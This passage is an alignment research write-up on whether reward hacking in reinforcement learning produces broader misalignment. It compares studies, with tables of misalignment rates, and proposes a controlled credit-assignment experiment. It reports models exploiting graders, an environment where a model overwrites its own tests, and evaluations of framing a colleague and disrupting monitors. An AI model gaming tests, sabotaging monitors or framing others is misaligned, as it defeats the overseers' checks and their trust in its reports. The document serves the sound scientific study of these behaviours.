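In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. They used DAPO to train on programming problems with three known exploits. The grader gave one reward for using the required format and another, weighted four times as heavily, for also passing the tests. Every token in a response therefore got the same credit.

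In one set of runs, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits. Both Olmo models then learned to use the exploits, but the misalignment that followed varied a lot between runs.

| Model and run | Average misalignment rate | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
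| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The last two columns are individual tests included in the average. Compared with control runs, which used the same training with the exploits disabled, the increase was significant for the 32-billion-parameter model but less clearly so for the smaller one, whose control run had also drifted. When prompts described the exploits instead, GPT-OSS-120B learned them with little increase in misalignment, so learning exploits under uniform credit is not enough to cause broad misalignment.

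Golechha and colleagues also saw more misalignment without a KL penalty than with one. The penalty acts on each token separately, so it may be another way that token-level updates influence dispositions. But they consider the finding preliminary because they haven't repeated it with enough random seeds.

Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on more varied coding environments, without synthetic documents or a KL penalty. Both models learned to exploit graders and sometimes did so in new environments. But they scored about zero on six tests of harmful behaviour, except that Kimi sometimes failed one of them, as it had before training. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since fine-tuning them on insecure code produced it.

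Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive to cheat. More precise credit might have contributed to this, if it favours separate tricks over a broad tendency. But the two studies also differ in their models, environments and preparation, and Yudelson and Ivanov list their training algorithm as only one of several possible explanations.

### An experiment that would settle the question

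No published experiment seems to change only the precision of credit and then measure behaviour outside the training task. The closest comparisons measure skill.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* keeps each reward's total credit for a response the same and changes only how that credit is divided among the tokens. On instructions with constraint types absent from training, this raised accuracy by 2.4 points for one model and 3.2 for another. The standard deviations between runs were 1.5 to 2.6 points, so these gains are uncertain. The paper did not measure dispositions, and its method would not have isolated the effect of precise credit on them, because the method's weights can also change the average update.

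*ProCredit* (2026) gives an agent credit for progress by turn or by token. A 4-billion-parameter model completed 8.3 percentage points more tasks with turn credit than with token credit, and a 9-billion-parameter model completed 3.6 points more. But the token version spreads each turn's reward evenly over its tokens, so its finer credit contains no more information about which tokens helped.

A better experiment would use methods with the same average gradient. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* provides a suitable environment, in which Qwen3-4B can overwrite the tests for its own code. The main comparison would need three kinds of run:

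| Run | Credit | Noise | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | RLOO | High | Policy gradient |
| Precise | Step values from enough fresh continuations | Low | Same |
| Precise with added noise | Step values plus random numbers that average zero | High | Same |

If the precise runs differed from both of the others, the amount of noise would be the likely cause. If only the uniform runs differed from the rest, the cause would more likely be how uniform credit links the tokens of a response, for example by reinforcing everything after a good start.

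Each batch should produce one update, without clipping, a KL penalty, or division by length or standard deviation. Researchers should first estimate each method's average gradient from many samples at the same checkpoint and confirm that the averages agree. They should then compare the methods using plain gradient descent, and again using Adam, since Adam could introduce a difference of its own.

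The environment should include an exploit that works in one step, another that needs preparation, and a choice between two harmless phrases that doesn't affect the reward. After training, researchers would measure how often the model uses each phrase in ordinary conversation, whether it exploits graders in unfamiliar environments, and how it does on misalignment tests. They should compare models with the same rate of exploitation during training as well as models with the same number of updates. If they compared models only by number of updates, a method that learns the exploit sooner would look as if it had produced a different disposition.

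The first prediction is mainly about variation between runs, so testing it would require many runs. With 20 runs of each kind, a standard statistical test would detect a doubling of the standard deviation about 90% of the time, if the results are roughly normally distributed. Differences in average misalignment are harder to detect. The two Olmo 7B runs scored 65% and 39% on Frame Colleague, which suggests a standard deviation of about 18 points. With 20 runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of nearly 6 points.
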